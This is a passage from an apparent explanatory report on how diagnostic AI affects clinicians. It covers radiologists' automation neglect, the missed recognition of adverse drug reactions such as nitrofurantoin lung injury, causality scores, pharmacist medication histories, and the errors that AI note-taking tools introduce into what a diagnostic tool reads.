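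The 4.0% is less secure than it looks, because the experts who set the standard had seen the history. Agarwal and colleagues also scored the answers against a standard built from participants who had seen only the X-ray, and on that measure history gave no benefit (+0.003). Neither standard is neutral, because readers with the history will tend to agree with other readers who have it, and using the history cannot improve a score against a standard made without it. The benefit also shrank to 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero, when the researchers corrected each radiologist's probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence.

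The "history" in this experiment consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, which was sometimes as short as "Trauma" or the patient's age and sex with "chest pain". It did not include a checked medication history. The experiment also scored radiologists on judging whether a finding was present, not on identifying its cause. Knowing when a patient started a medicine may help a great deal in explaining an opacity but little in seeing it, so we can probably learn little from this experiment about the value of a medication history.

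### How the radiologists used the AI

The AI could have helped, since its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of a radiologist's judgment with the AI's prediction would have beaten 86% of them. The radiologists took its predictions into account, moving their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. Distrust doesn't obviously explain the lack of improvement, because in a survey at the end only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

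The AI's average effect was roughly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did worse with the AI when they had been confident without it that nothing was there.

In the version of the equation that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8. In that version, the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, so they showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

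These two mistakes can partly cancel each other out. With the estimated weights, the radiologist who saw the shadow would count it twice but end at about 83% instead of 94%. That is close to the 80% she should give if the AI had added nothing.

These two mistakes don't always cancel out. If a radiologist's only mistake is to underweight the AI, she adjusts her estimate too little but in the right direction, so any change in her decision is an improvement. If she ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own, she can adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a faint shadow and thinks an opacity is fairly likely, and the AI then returns a middling score. If the AI would normally give a shadow like that a higher score, she should lower her estimate. But she may raise it if she treats the score as independent evidence.

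Agarwal and colleagues checked this by grouping the readings by the predicted effect of ignoring the overlap. In about a quarter of them, the radiologist should still have done better with the AI despite ignoring the overlap, and her deviation fell by 0.095. In 22.5%, ignoring it should have sent her in the wrong direction, and her deviation rose by 0.042. In the remaining half or so, the theory makes no firm prediction, and her deviation rose by 0.032. Large gains in a minority of readings were offset by smaller losses in the rest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches the compatible conclusion that an informative AI prediction can make human decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

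The exact weights are somewhat uncertain. When the researchers corrected each radiologist's probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64. The radiologists still underweighted the AI, but they gave it almost as much weight as their own information. The corrected version fitted the data considerably worse.

The AI's scores may also have been too high. In the largest group, its average prediction was about 31%, while the expert panel found each of the two conditions in only about 13% to 17% of patients. A radiologist who took a score of 30% at face value might therefore have raised her estimate too far, even without double counting. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI's predictions meant. A hospital could help correct such a mistaken idea by checking how often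 its own patients with each score had the condition.

### What this does to the simple account

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, and the patient's history did not become measurably less useful when the AI was available. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation for overlooked symptoms and medicines, which is that clinicians trust the AI too much and so give the history too little weight. If a hospital responded to such oversights by telling all its radiologists to trust the AI less, they might well use it less effectively.

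Other evidence on weighting appears mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares a separate experiment on AI recommendations with the radiologists' data and finds automation neglect in both. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, people's judgments shifted towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate. They relied on it more under time pressure, and those who reported more professional experience relied on it less.

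The pathology result does not contradict the other two. The radiologists' judgments also shifted towards the AI, but not far enough. A shift is excessive only if it is larger than a perfect reasoner's would be, and the size of the shift alone does not show that. Even a small shift does harm when the prediction is badly wrong, so automation neglect on average is compatible with the losses that Jabbour and colleagues found with a biased model.

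Individual results can also differ from the average. In the radiology experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. According to later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### Giving the case to one reader

A hospital might do better not to ask radiologists to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for using the AI's prediction alone to assign each case to the AI, a radiologist without the AI, or a radiologist with it. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 a case and varied the cost of a missed finding.

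For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists become involved in up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case, the most accurate policy led to fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of radiologist time per case. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would use the AI in many more cases, so the result depends on radiologists continuing to combine it incorrectly.

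The calculation treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would not change their behaviour if they knew how the hospital had selected their cases. It also covers only whether an opacity is present. A hospital that let the AI decide that would still need someone to ask what had caused the opacity and find out about the patient's medicines.

### When nobody looks

The radiologists in this experiment had the history on the screen in every case where they were allowed to see it, so they did not have to look for it. Doctors usually have to ask when a patient started a medicine, and an AI suggestion could make them less likely to ask. If they don't ask, they can't take the date into account, and the probability of pneumonia in the first example stays at 90%, however well they would have weighed the date.

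The clearest evidence of reduced search comes from outside medicine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students in a simulated flying task kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Only half had an automated aid, which announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges were always accurate.

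On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges or map showed plainly. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. Any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing, so students with the aid probably missed more because they were watching less, not because their judgment was worse. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

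The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but this evidently did not make them keep checking the gauges. Similarly, a clinician who says she doesn't fully trust the software may still ask fewer questions when she has it.

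The experiment recorded only responses, so it could not show whether students who followed a wrong instruction had failed to check the gauges and map or had checked and discounted them. It also differs from diagnosis in ways that could exaggerate the effect. Keeping the symbol on its target took constant attention, and a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, whereas a doctor can ask about medicines at any point in a consultation. *Black Box Warning* nevertheless predicts similar omissions when clinicians use LLMs, such as failing to ask about allergies.

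Experiments with doctors give less support to the idea that suggestions cut the search short. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with UK family doctors. They expected a list of possible diagnoses to make the doctors search more widely and judge information more evenly, but found no clear and consistent effect in either direction.

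In the first experiment, 194 doctors each diagnosed two written cases, one with a list of suggestions and one without. They gave an initial diagnosis, then received further findings that were open to more than one interpretation. They changed their diagnosis 50.0% of the time with the list and 46.9% without it, and ordered 3.18 investigations with it and 3.15 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Doctors who saw the list with their first case changed their diagnosis more often overall, so some of its effect may have carried over to the second case and made the comparison harder to interpret.

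Confidence in the initial diagnosis mattered much more consistently. Across the experiments, more confident doctors searched less, judged new information more in favour of their first idea and changed their diagnosis less often. In the first experiment, each extra point of certainty on a 0-to-10 scale was associated with about 20% lower odds of changing the diagnosis. This does not prove that confidence caused the narrower search, because the researchers did not assign confidence at random and a doctor may be confident because the case is clear. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that doctors who see their own hypothesis on a list may become more confident in it. If so, software that agrees with doctors could indirectly lead them to search less.

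These lists contained 18 and 23 diagnoses, so they are a poor stand-in for a single label such as "pneumonia". A long list can remind a doctor of a diagnosis she hasn't considered. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* cites two studies, in the UK and Greece, in which GPs who received a list at the start of a simulated consultation diagnosed more accurately. It also cites evidence that GPs who did not acknowledge the possibility of cancer after reading the opening description were less likely to diagnose it at the end. A suggestion can therefore widen or narrow the search, depending partly on whether it adds a possibility or repeats the one the doctor already has in mind.

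### When a finding is read to fit

A doctor may also see the start date but misjudge what it means. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) discusses predecisional information distortion, which is evaluating new information in a way that favours the leading option. Bayes' rule assumes that the doctor judges the likelihood ratio of each new fact without regard to which diagnosis is leading, but with distortion, the leading diagnosis changes that judgement.

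In the first example, the start date favoured a drug reaction tenfold. A doctor already leaning towards pneumonia might treat the date as favouring the reaction only twofold. The odds of pneumonia would then fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, leaving its probability at 82% instead of 47%. She would have asked the right question and considered the answer, but her initial leaning would have led her to give it too little weight.

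Distortion can strengthen the case for the leading diagnosis or weaken the case for its rival. A doctor who favors pneumonia might treat a fever as strong evidence for it, although a drug reaction can cause fever too, or she might discount the drug reaction by dismissing the date the patient started the medicine. Nurek and Kostopoulou explain that the usual method, which tracks people's preferences as each piece of information arrives, measures only the leader's total advantage and cannot separate the two effects. Newer response scales can, but the way researchers ask the question may change how doctors judge the information. Nurek and Kostopoulou examined that possibility with 50 family doctors who thought aloud as they worked.

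Distortion is hard to identify from a final diagnosis. A doctor who thinks the start date favours a reaction only twofold ends at 82%, and so does one who correctly judges it to be tenfold but gives it 30% of its proper weight. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask doctors how strongly the start date points to a drug reaction, then compare the answers of those who had seen the software's suggestion with the answers of those who had not.

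## Checking whether a medicine is the cause

Doctors often overlook medicines as a cause of illness even when no software is involved. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking experts, usually pharmacists and doctors, which patients' illnesses involved a medicine, then comparing their answers with what the treating doctors thought. Many of these studies count adverse drug events, meaning any harm related to a medicine, including harm from errors and doses not taken. Hohl, Kuramoto and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adverse drug event reporting in administrative data from emergency departments*, found such events in 221 of 1,574 patients (14%) at two emergency departments in Vancouver.

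Some of the patients in that 14% had more than one event. Only 74 of the 237 events were adverse drug reactions, meaning the medicine did harm at a suitable dose. In 62, the patient had not taken or received a medicine. Most of the others involved a wrong dose, a wrong drug or an untreated condition. A third of the events were not the reason the patient had come in. Every patient had taken at least one medicine in the previous two weeks, so the rate among all emergency patients was probably lower.

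Counting only adverse drug reactions gives a much smaller figure. In *Do emergency physicians attribute drug-related emergency department visits to medication-related problems?*, Hohl, Zed and colleagues (2010) found them in 44 of 944 patients, or 4.7%. The 74 reactions in the later Vancouver study give almost exactly the same rate. Counts based on existing records can be lower still. A Korean record review, *Adverse drug events leading to emergency department visits*, found that such events led to 3.5% of 59,428 visits, but records leave a lot out. Only 15 of the 221 Vancouver patients had a diagnosis code that clearly pointed to a medicine.

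The Vancouver figure most relevant to the woman on nitrofurantoin is for breathlessness, which was the main complaint of 96 patients. An adverse drug event explained it in 14 of them, about one in seven, though some of the 14 may have been people with asthma who had stopped using their inhalers. An acute lung reaction to nitrofurantoin is rare, but the figure suggests that medicines in general are not rarely involved when someone arrives short of breath.

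### How often doctors miss them

*Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions* (Noorda, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2022) estimates that emergency doctors miss or misdiagnose about 40–60% of drug-related problems. It cites three studies, including one from 2010 in which Hohl and colleagues interviewed doctors at the end of each shift. For *Adverse drug event nonrecognition in emergency departments* (2014), Roulet, Ballereau and colleagues searched the notes of a French emergency department for any sign that the doctor had suspected a medicine. For *Drug-related emergency department visits by elderly patients presenting with non-specific complaints* (2013), Nickel, Ruedinger and colleagues compared the diagnosis made on the day of the visit with one that experts made after 30 days of follow-up, in 633 Swiss patients with vague complaints such as general weakness.

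Two other studies fall well outside that range. In *Recognition of adverse drug events in older hospitalized medical patients* (2012), Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues had a doctor and a pharmacist review the records of 250 patients on Dutch medical wards who were 65 or over and taking at least five medicines. In *Drug-related emergency department visits* (2022), Nymoen, Björk and colleagues had a panel classify 402 visits to an Oslo hospital, then checked whether the discharge notes mentioned a medicine as a possible cause.

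| Study | Cases the experts found | What counted as recognition | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohl and colleagues (2010) | 78 | The doctor attributed the visit to a medicine when interviewed | 37% |
| Roulet and colleagues (2014) | 90 | Any sign in the emergency notes of suspicion, diagnosis or management | 60% |
| Nickel and colleagues | 77 | A drug-related diagnosis on the day of the visit | about 60% |
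| Klopotowska and colleagues | 151 present on admission | Any sign in the records of the hospital stay | 19.9% |
| Nymoen and colleagues | 79 | An explicit statement in the discharge note | 89% |

Much of the spread comes from the third column. The 37% combines 14 cases where the doctor blamed something other than a medicine and 15 where the doctor was uncertain. An uncertain doctor has at least considered the medicine, so doctors may have dismissed or never thought of it in closer to 18% of cases.

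The Oslo figure is even harder to interpret, because a discharge note that doesn't mention a medicine is weak evidence that nobody thought of it. Pharmacists had reviewed every patient's medicines during the visit and told the responsible doctor what they found. They had recorded a suspicion in 82% of the visits that the panel later called drug-related. Most of these doctors had therefore received a warning, yet only nine of the 79 discharge notes mentioned a medicine as a possible cause. Some doctors may have disagreed with the pharmacist, and others may have changed the treatment without writing down why.

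The setting also matters. Patients on the Dutch wards stayed for a median of about six days, so their teams had much longer to reconsider a diagnosis than an emergency doctor has. Emergency doctors had also sometimes suggested a medicine as the cause in the admission summary. Nickel and colleagues' patients, by contrast, were among the hardest to diagnose, with a median age of 81 and no specific symptoms.

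The experts could also be wrong. The Oslo panel rated 62 of its 79 cases only "possibly" drug-related, and doctors had documented 6.5% of those, compared with 29.4% of the "probable" ones. The Dutch teams missed 35% of the events that the experts rated possible, but 18% of those they rated probable or nearly certain. So some of the misses in these studies are disagreements about doubtful cases. Such disagreements can't explain all the misses, because the Dutch teams also missed 21 of 127 events (16.5%) that the experts rated severe, life-threatening or fatal.

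The teams missed 52% of the events that worsened an existing problem or delayed recovery from one (45 of 86), but only 5% of those that appeared as a new problem (9 of 183). *Assessment of adverse drug event recognition by emergency physicians*, an earlier French study by Roulet, Ballereau and colleagues (2013), found a similar difference. Doctors recognised 57.1% of the events that were a direct effect of a medicine, but only 25.4% of those in which the medicine was one factor among several.

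Once doctors have diagnosed pneumonia in the woman with the opacity, a continuing drug reaction will look like pneumonia that is slow to clear. These studies show that doctors already have trouble recognizing a medicine's effect behind another illness. None of them tested diagnostic software, so they can't show whether a suggestion of "pneumonia" would lead doctors to miss more of these effects.

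### From a medicine list to a time line

The check starts with a medication history, a verified account of what the patient takes. For each product, the doctor or pharmacist asks when the patient started it, whether the dose has changed and when the patient last took it. Patients may not mention products they bought without a prescription, take only occasionally or recently stopped taking, so these need separate questions. Missed doses also need a separate question because they accounted for about a quarter of the Vancouver events.

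The next step is to compare the answers with another source. *Involvement of Pharmacists in the Emergency Department to Correct Errors* (Goulas, Lohan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a pharmacy team in Montpellier did this. The team interviewed the patient or a relative, then consulted prescriptions, medical records, the patient's usual pharmacy, the family doctor or a nurse. It used an average of 2.9 sources per patient and contacted the pharmacy for 77% of histories. Goulas and colleagues cite evidence that the pharmacy is the most reliable and complete source, so it is a good choice when there is time for only one call. But only the patient can say which of the dispensed tablets are still in the packet.

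The doctor then puts medicines and symptoms on one time line. Here is an invented one for the 72-year-old woman, counting from the day she started nitrofurantoin:

| Day | Medicines | Symptoms and findings |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Ramipril for blood pressure, same dose for three years | No cough |
| 0 | Starts a seven-day course of nitrofurantoin | Pain on passing urine |
| 2–4 | Takes ibuprofen bought at a supermarket | Pain eases |
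| 6 | Course due to end, but she has missed doses and carries on | Well |
| 8 | Still taking nitrofurantoin | Fever, dry cough, breathlessness, lung opacity |

Ramipril is an unlikely cause, although it can cause a dry cough and a doctor reading a plain list of her medicines might settle on it. She took the same dose for three years without coughing, and it would not explain the fever or the opacity. Ibuprofen lowers fever, so it could have hidden an earlier start to the illness if she had taken it for longer. Nitrofurantoin is the recent change that best fits. A hospital list based on the prescription would show that the course had ended two days before, but she was still taking it.

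Dose changes need their own entries, because a medicine that someone has taken safely for years can become a possible cause when the dose goes up. The time line may also have to go back a long way. If an illness developed slowly, as it did for the woman who had taken nitrofurantoin for about 15 months, a time line covering only the past few weeks would show no change.

### Testing the suspicion

A doctor who suspects a medicine checks whether it is known to cause this illness and whether the timing fits. Product labels and drug-information databases cover both, and nitrofurantoin meets both conditions. A match is stronger evidence for a distinctive pattern, such as fever with a lung opacity about a week after the first dose, than for nausea, which appears on a great many labels. If the symptoms began before the first dose, the medicine did not start the illness, though it may have made it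 worse.

Next, the woman needs tests for infection and other possible causes, and her doctors should also consider heart failure. Even if they find another cause, the medicine may still have contributed. Roulet and colleagues (2013) found that doctors most often missed a medicine's part in an illness when other factors were also involved. It helps to check whether the other cause explains all the findings and when they appeared.

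The doctor must then decide whether to stop the medicine and watch what happens. This decision is easy for nitrofurantoin because the UK regulator advises stopping it and other antibiotics can treat a bladder infection. Stopping other medicines can be dangerous. In Nickel and colleagues' study, two patients developed status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, after not taking their epilepsy medicine as prescribed. In such cases the doctor might lower the dose, switch to an alternative or ask a specialist.

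Improvement after stopping a medicine suggests that the medicine was the cause only if nothing else changed. If the woman starts treatment for pneumonia on the day she stops nitrofurantoin, her doctor should record that the cause is still uncertain. Otherwise the next doctor will read "pneumonia, resolved" and may prescribe nitrofurantoin again for her next bladder infection. *Emergency department-based medication review on outpatient health services utilization* cites an estimate that up to 55% of older adults admitted with an adverse drug event take the suspect medicine again within six months of discharge. In Montpellier, only 41.0% of emergency discharge reports mentioned the event, and 30.5% named the medicine involved.

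### Prescribing cascades

A doctor who mistakes a medicine's side effect for a new illness may prescribe another medicine to treat it. This is called a prescribing cascade.

Klopotowska and colleagues describe a 90-year-old man who had recently started mirtazapine, an antidepressant. He came to hospital breathless, sleepy and swollen with fluid. Mirtazapine is known to cause both sleepiness and swelling. The team diagnosed pneumonia and gave antibiotics, treated the swelling with intravenous furosemide, which makes the body pass more water, and continued the mirtazapine. He returned one day after going home, sleepier and more swollen. After a geriatrician advised on the case, the team stopped mirtazapine, and the sleepiness and swelling resolved. Klopotowska and colleagues don't report what happened to his breathlessness, so he may have had pneumonia as well.

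The furosemide prescription made this a cascade, which could have continued. Furosemide can lower the level of sodium in the blood, which can cause confusion, and a doctor might have prescribed a sedative for the confusion. An algorithm that suggested heart failure as the cause of the swelling would have encouraged the same furosemide prescription.

A timeline helps reveal a prescribing cascade if it also records why the patient started each medicine. The patient took furosemide for swelling that appeared soon after starting mirtazapine. When a patient takes one medicine for a symptom that began after starting another, the earlier medicine is worth checking as a possible cause.

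### Scoring the nitrofurantoin case

Several scoring systems, including the widely used Naranjo score, are meant to make these judgments more consistent. *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug reactions and adverse drug events*, a study from Lahore, describes the Naranjo score as ten questions answered yes, no or don't know, with each answer worth between −1 and 2 points. A total of 9 or more means the reaction is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

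Suppose the woman stops nitrofurantoin and gets better. Her score depends heavily on whether her doctors can rule out pneumonia and other causes:

| Question | Pneumonia still plausible | Other causes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | 1 | 1 |
| Did the illness begin after she took the medicine? | 2 | 2 |
| Did she improve after stopping it? | 1 | 1 |
| Could another cause explain the illness? | −1 | 2 |
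| Six other questions, answers unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3, "possible" | 6, "probable" |

When she first arrives, her score is only 2 because nobody knows yet whether stopping the medicine will help. She gets the third point only after the doctor has made the decision that the score might have informed, and she gets it regardless of any pneumonia treatment she received at the same time.

One of the six unanswered questions is whether the illness returned when the patient took the medicine again. A yes adds 2 points, which would make the reaction "probable" for the published patient who fell ill again after restarting nitrofurantoin, even with pneumonia still a plausible cause. Doctors rarely have this evidence, because deliberately restarting a medicine that may have injured the lungs would be dangerous. Other answers are often missing too. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate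 adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions recorded at a children's hospital and found that four of the ten questions were answered "unknown" more than 85% of the time.

The score also makes little use of timing. An illness that begins after the medicine earns 2 points whether the gap is eight days or three years, so the length of the gap, which made nitrofurantoin suspicious, doesn't change the score. No question covers how common the reaction is compared with other possible causes. A score of 3 is therefore not a probability, and a doctor can't use it as the odds in Bayes' rule.

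A rating of "possible" is very easy to reach. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury* objects that a drug can be rated "possible" simply because the patient took it, even when essential information is missing. If the woman had tripped on a kerb and broken her wrist on day eight, nitrofurantoin would score 2 for timing and −1 because the fall is an obvious alternative cause, and the total of 1 would make the drug a "possible" cause of the fracture.

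Different people can also give the same case different scores. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators applied the Naranjo score to 40 cases. Two investigators agreed on the category in 43% to 93% of cases, depending on the pair. Overall agreement was 0.45 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the woman's case, for example, a scorer who thought the X-ray was objective evidence of the reaction would add a point for that question. The Liverpool tool, a proposed replacement, also reached only moderate agreement, and it rated far more of the same cases "definite" (45%, against 3% with the Naranjo score).

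The Naranjo score performs particularly badly for liver damage. *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* reports a sensitivity of 54% compared with RUCAM, a scoring system designed for the liver, so the Naranjo score identified only about half of the drug-related cases. A low Naranjo score is therefore not a good reason to stop investigating. Its questions are a useful reminder of what to find out, and the answers are worth recording even if nobody calculates the score.

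### Pharmacists in the emergency department

An obvious remedy is to have someone with the time and training take the medication history. In Montpellier, Goulas and colleagues compared pharmacists' medication histories with doctors' usual ones for 735 emergency patients with an adverse drug event. Neither group saw the other's list. The doctors listed an average of 6.6 daily medicines per patient and the pharmacists 8.8, and 93.1% of the doctors' lists contained at least one error.

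Many such errors are harmless, so the figures for the medicines that contributed to the events are more useful. The doctors had omitted or misnamed 242 (23.1%) of these 1,047 medicines, and the dose or frequency was missing or wrong for another 28.2%. An expert committee concluded that nobody would have detected the events caused by the 242 medicines without the pharmacists' corrections.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to verify, because the committee already knew the answers. A doctor might have discovered a missing blood thinner an hour later, when the bleeding prompted them to ask about one. The comparison also treated the pharmacists' list as correct. It covered names, doses and frequencies but not start dates, so a doctor's list could match the pharmacist's and still lack the start date, which is the date that matters most in the nitrofurantoin case.

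Similar caution applies to the Oslo pharmacists' 82% detection rate. The panel did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, but it worked from the medicine lists and problems they had recorded, so some agreement was likely. The contrast with the discharge notes also shows that a suspicion reported to one doctor may not reach the next.

Few departments could provide this service for everyone. The Montpellier team of one senior pharmacist, one trainee and four students covered 6.9% of visits. Emergency Care BC's *Adverse Drug Events*, a guide for Canadian clinicians, recommends a short screening rule to choose which patients get a detailed review. According to the guide, the rule identifies 90% of patients with adverse drug events, but the guide does not say how many other patients it selects, which determines the workload. The guide also reports that the median hospital stay was 10% shorter when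 three hospitals introduced pharmacist-led reviews. Most other results here cover only whether someone spotted an event, not what happened to patients.

### Checklists and trigger tools

Hellinger, Bertsche and colleagues (2025), in *Checklist-Based Identification of Adverse Drug Reactions in Emergency Department Patients*, tested a checklist on 34,747 records from a year at a German university hospital. A clinical pharmacist applied it to each record without seeing the discharge notes, then read those notes to see whether the emergency doctor had documented a reaction. Using the checklist, the pharmacist identified reactions as the reason for 2,071 visits (6.0%), while doctors had documented them in 828 (2.4%). The pharmacist found all but 15 of the doctors' cases and another 1,258 that the doctors had not documented, or about one for every 28 records reviewed.

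The two methods differed most in cases with many possible explanations. Doctors may have overlooked a reaction to a medicine in 80% of patients who had fallen, whereas the methods largely agreed on allergic reactions and intoxications.

These results don't show that doctors would do equally well with the checklist. The study compared a pharmacist who reviewed records afterwards with doctors working in a busy department. No pharmacist worked without the checklist, so the profession, the extra time and the checklist could each have contributed to the result. Most of the reactions were only "possible", and nobody followed the patients to see whether they improved without the medicine. Hellinger and colleagues acknowledge that the full checklist takes a long time, and suggest using it only for high-risk patients or giving the job to specially trained staff. A trial that assigned the checklist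 to some doctors and not others would be a better test.

A trigger tool saves time by looking only for particular combinations of a medicine and an event, such as an opioid and constipation. Noorda and colleagues tested one from a Dutch national guideline on the records of 345 patients on a geriatric ward, all aged at least 70 and taking at least five medicines. The tool found 941 combinations. A geriatrician and a pharmacist judged 393 of them (41.8%) to be at least possible adverse drug reactions. The usual medical team had already recognised 83.5% of these, and 97.1% of those the reviewers considered probable or certain.

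The tool was therefore of very little use to that ward. Staff would have had to review 941 combinations to find 65 reactions that the team had missed, and only four of the 65 were probable or certain. The team may have recognised fewer reactions than these figures suggest, since the researchers also counted a reaction as recognised when a doctor had recorded the event and changed the medicine, whatever the reason. But the doctors were geriatric trainees supervised by specialists, who pay particular attention to medicines. Noorda and colleagues accept that the tool might be more useful to doctors with less experience of such reactions.

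The tool would not have helped the woman on nitrofurantoin. It links antibiotics only to vomiting and diarrhoea, and none of its ten groups of events includes a cough or a lung opacity. A list of common combinations is efficient because it leaves out rare ones, but doctors are less likely to know the rare ones. To catch her reaction, someone would have had to look up the side effects of the medicine she had just started.

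## Finding out what the tool has not been told

A diagnostic tool can connect the woman's illness with nitrofurantoin only if its input includes the drug, and the screen often doesn't show whether it does. A hospital can find out by asking the supplier for a list of every item the tool reads, where each item comes from, how far back the tool looks, when it updates, and what it does with an empty field. Some software fills empty fields with a typical value, so it treats a blood test that nobody has done as if the result were normal.

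Someone then writes down what the diagnosis needs and compares the two lists. For fever and a new lung opacity, the doctor needs the dated symptoms and medicines that make up the time line. The usual gaps depend on the kind of input:

| What the tool reads | What it could receive about the woman | How a medicine or symptom goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray image only | The opacity | The software has no place for a medicine or a date |
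| Coded record fields | Age, vital signs, blood results, this hospital's prescriptions | Another clinic prescribed the drug, or the course has officially ended; few records have a field for the day a cough began |
| Free-text notes | Whatever staff have written so far | Nobody asked, the note came after the tool ran, or note-taking software left the detail out |
| What the clinician types | Whatever the clinician thinks relevant | The clinician describes the cough and leaves out the bladder infection |

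The inventory has to be specific, because a supplier can truthfully say that its product reads medicines when it reads only the hospital's active prescriptions. For this woman, those prescriptions might well not include the nitrofurantoin.

### Old lists and late notes

Medicine lists are often wrong before any software receives them, as the Montpellier pharmacists found. A doctor can sometimes allow for this. Kappen and colleagues point out that clinicians judge information partly by how it was obtained, such as who performed a test. A doctor who notices that a list dates from last year's admission will probably ask again. Software that receives only names and doses has no such reason to doubt the list.

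Symptoms are even harder to find in a record. The day a cough began may be mentioned only in passing in a nurse's note, and some observations are never written down. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven intensive-care doctors and nurses in Bristol. The clinicians described "end-of-bed" information, such as how a patient looks and behaves, which they could not necessarily get from the computer.

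A detail can also be recorded too late for the tool to use it. Suppose a sepsis alert fires at 9:20 and a nurse records the nitrofurantoin at 9:45. The alert did not use that entry, but a doctor who reads both at 10:00 could easily assume that it did. Comparing the two time stamps shows which came first.

Late notes can also make a tool look better in published tests than it will be with real patients. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) tested LLMs on the same 1,053 cases using different versions of the record. The LLMs' diagnoses were about 20 percentage points more accurate with histories taken from discharge notes than with the patient's sex and main complaint alone. By discharge, doctors have usually worked out what was wrong, and they write the history accordingly. When the LLMs were instead given the vital signs and earlier history available on arrival, accuracy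 was only 0.2 points higher than with sex and main complaint (95% interval −2.2 to 2.8).

Hindsight does not explain all of the 20 points, because a discharge history also includes things the patient said on the first day that nobody entered in a coded field. Coded data could still be useful despite the 0.2, because the models chose among 50 broad groups of diagnoses, and an average over all of them could hide a large gain in the few cases where a medicine was the cause. But a buyer should ask whether a supplier's accuracy figure comes from text that existed when the tool would have run.

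### What AI note-taking software leaves out

Many clinicians now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. A diagnostic tool that reads that note inherits its errors and omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the omission rate is a share of the sentences spoken, while the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the note. If omissions occurred at random, a start date mentioned once would be left out about one time in 29.

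Errors in software-written consultation notes probably don't occur at random. In June and August 2026, Fox and colleagues used three commercial products to produce 565 notes from 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of other AI reviews then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, the panel failed to refute at least one error. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicine lists, with examples from 33 of the consultations. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

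Some dates were also wrong. Two of the products converted phrases such as "yesterday" into calendar dates, which is reasonable if the software has the right date for the consultation. But one of them also turned "last December" into December 2025, which contradicted the patient's stated age. On a medicine timeline, an invented start date is arguably worse than a missing one because it looks as though someone has checked it.

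Access to patient records, which the products lacked, might have prevented some of the errors. If invented names, sexes and dates are not counted, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. Omissions alone affected 15.4% of the notes, close to the 18% that Fox and colleagues cite from a 2026 pilot in which physicians evaluated their own AI-drafted notes. The figures depend heavily on how strictly the reviewer judges. When Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the same suspected errors, it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates therefore needs to know how each supplier counted errors.

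A clinician signs each note, but that is weak protection against omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* explains that a reviewer can see a false statement and delete it, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing. A doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of a shift may not recall that one patient mentioned a bladder infection.

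### What people leave out of a prompt

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured a further weakness of LLM assistants that rely on typed descriptions. In its randomized experiment, 1,298 UK adults who were not clinicians each played a patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. They had to name possible conditions and decide where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

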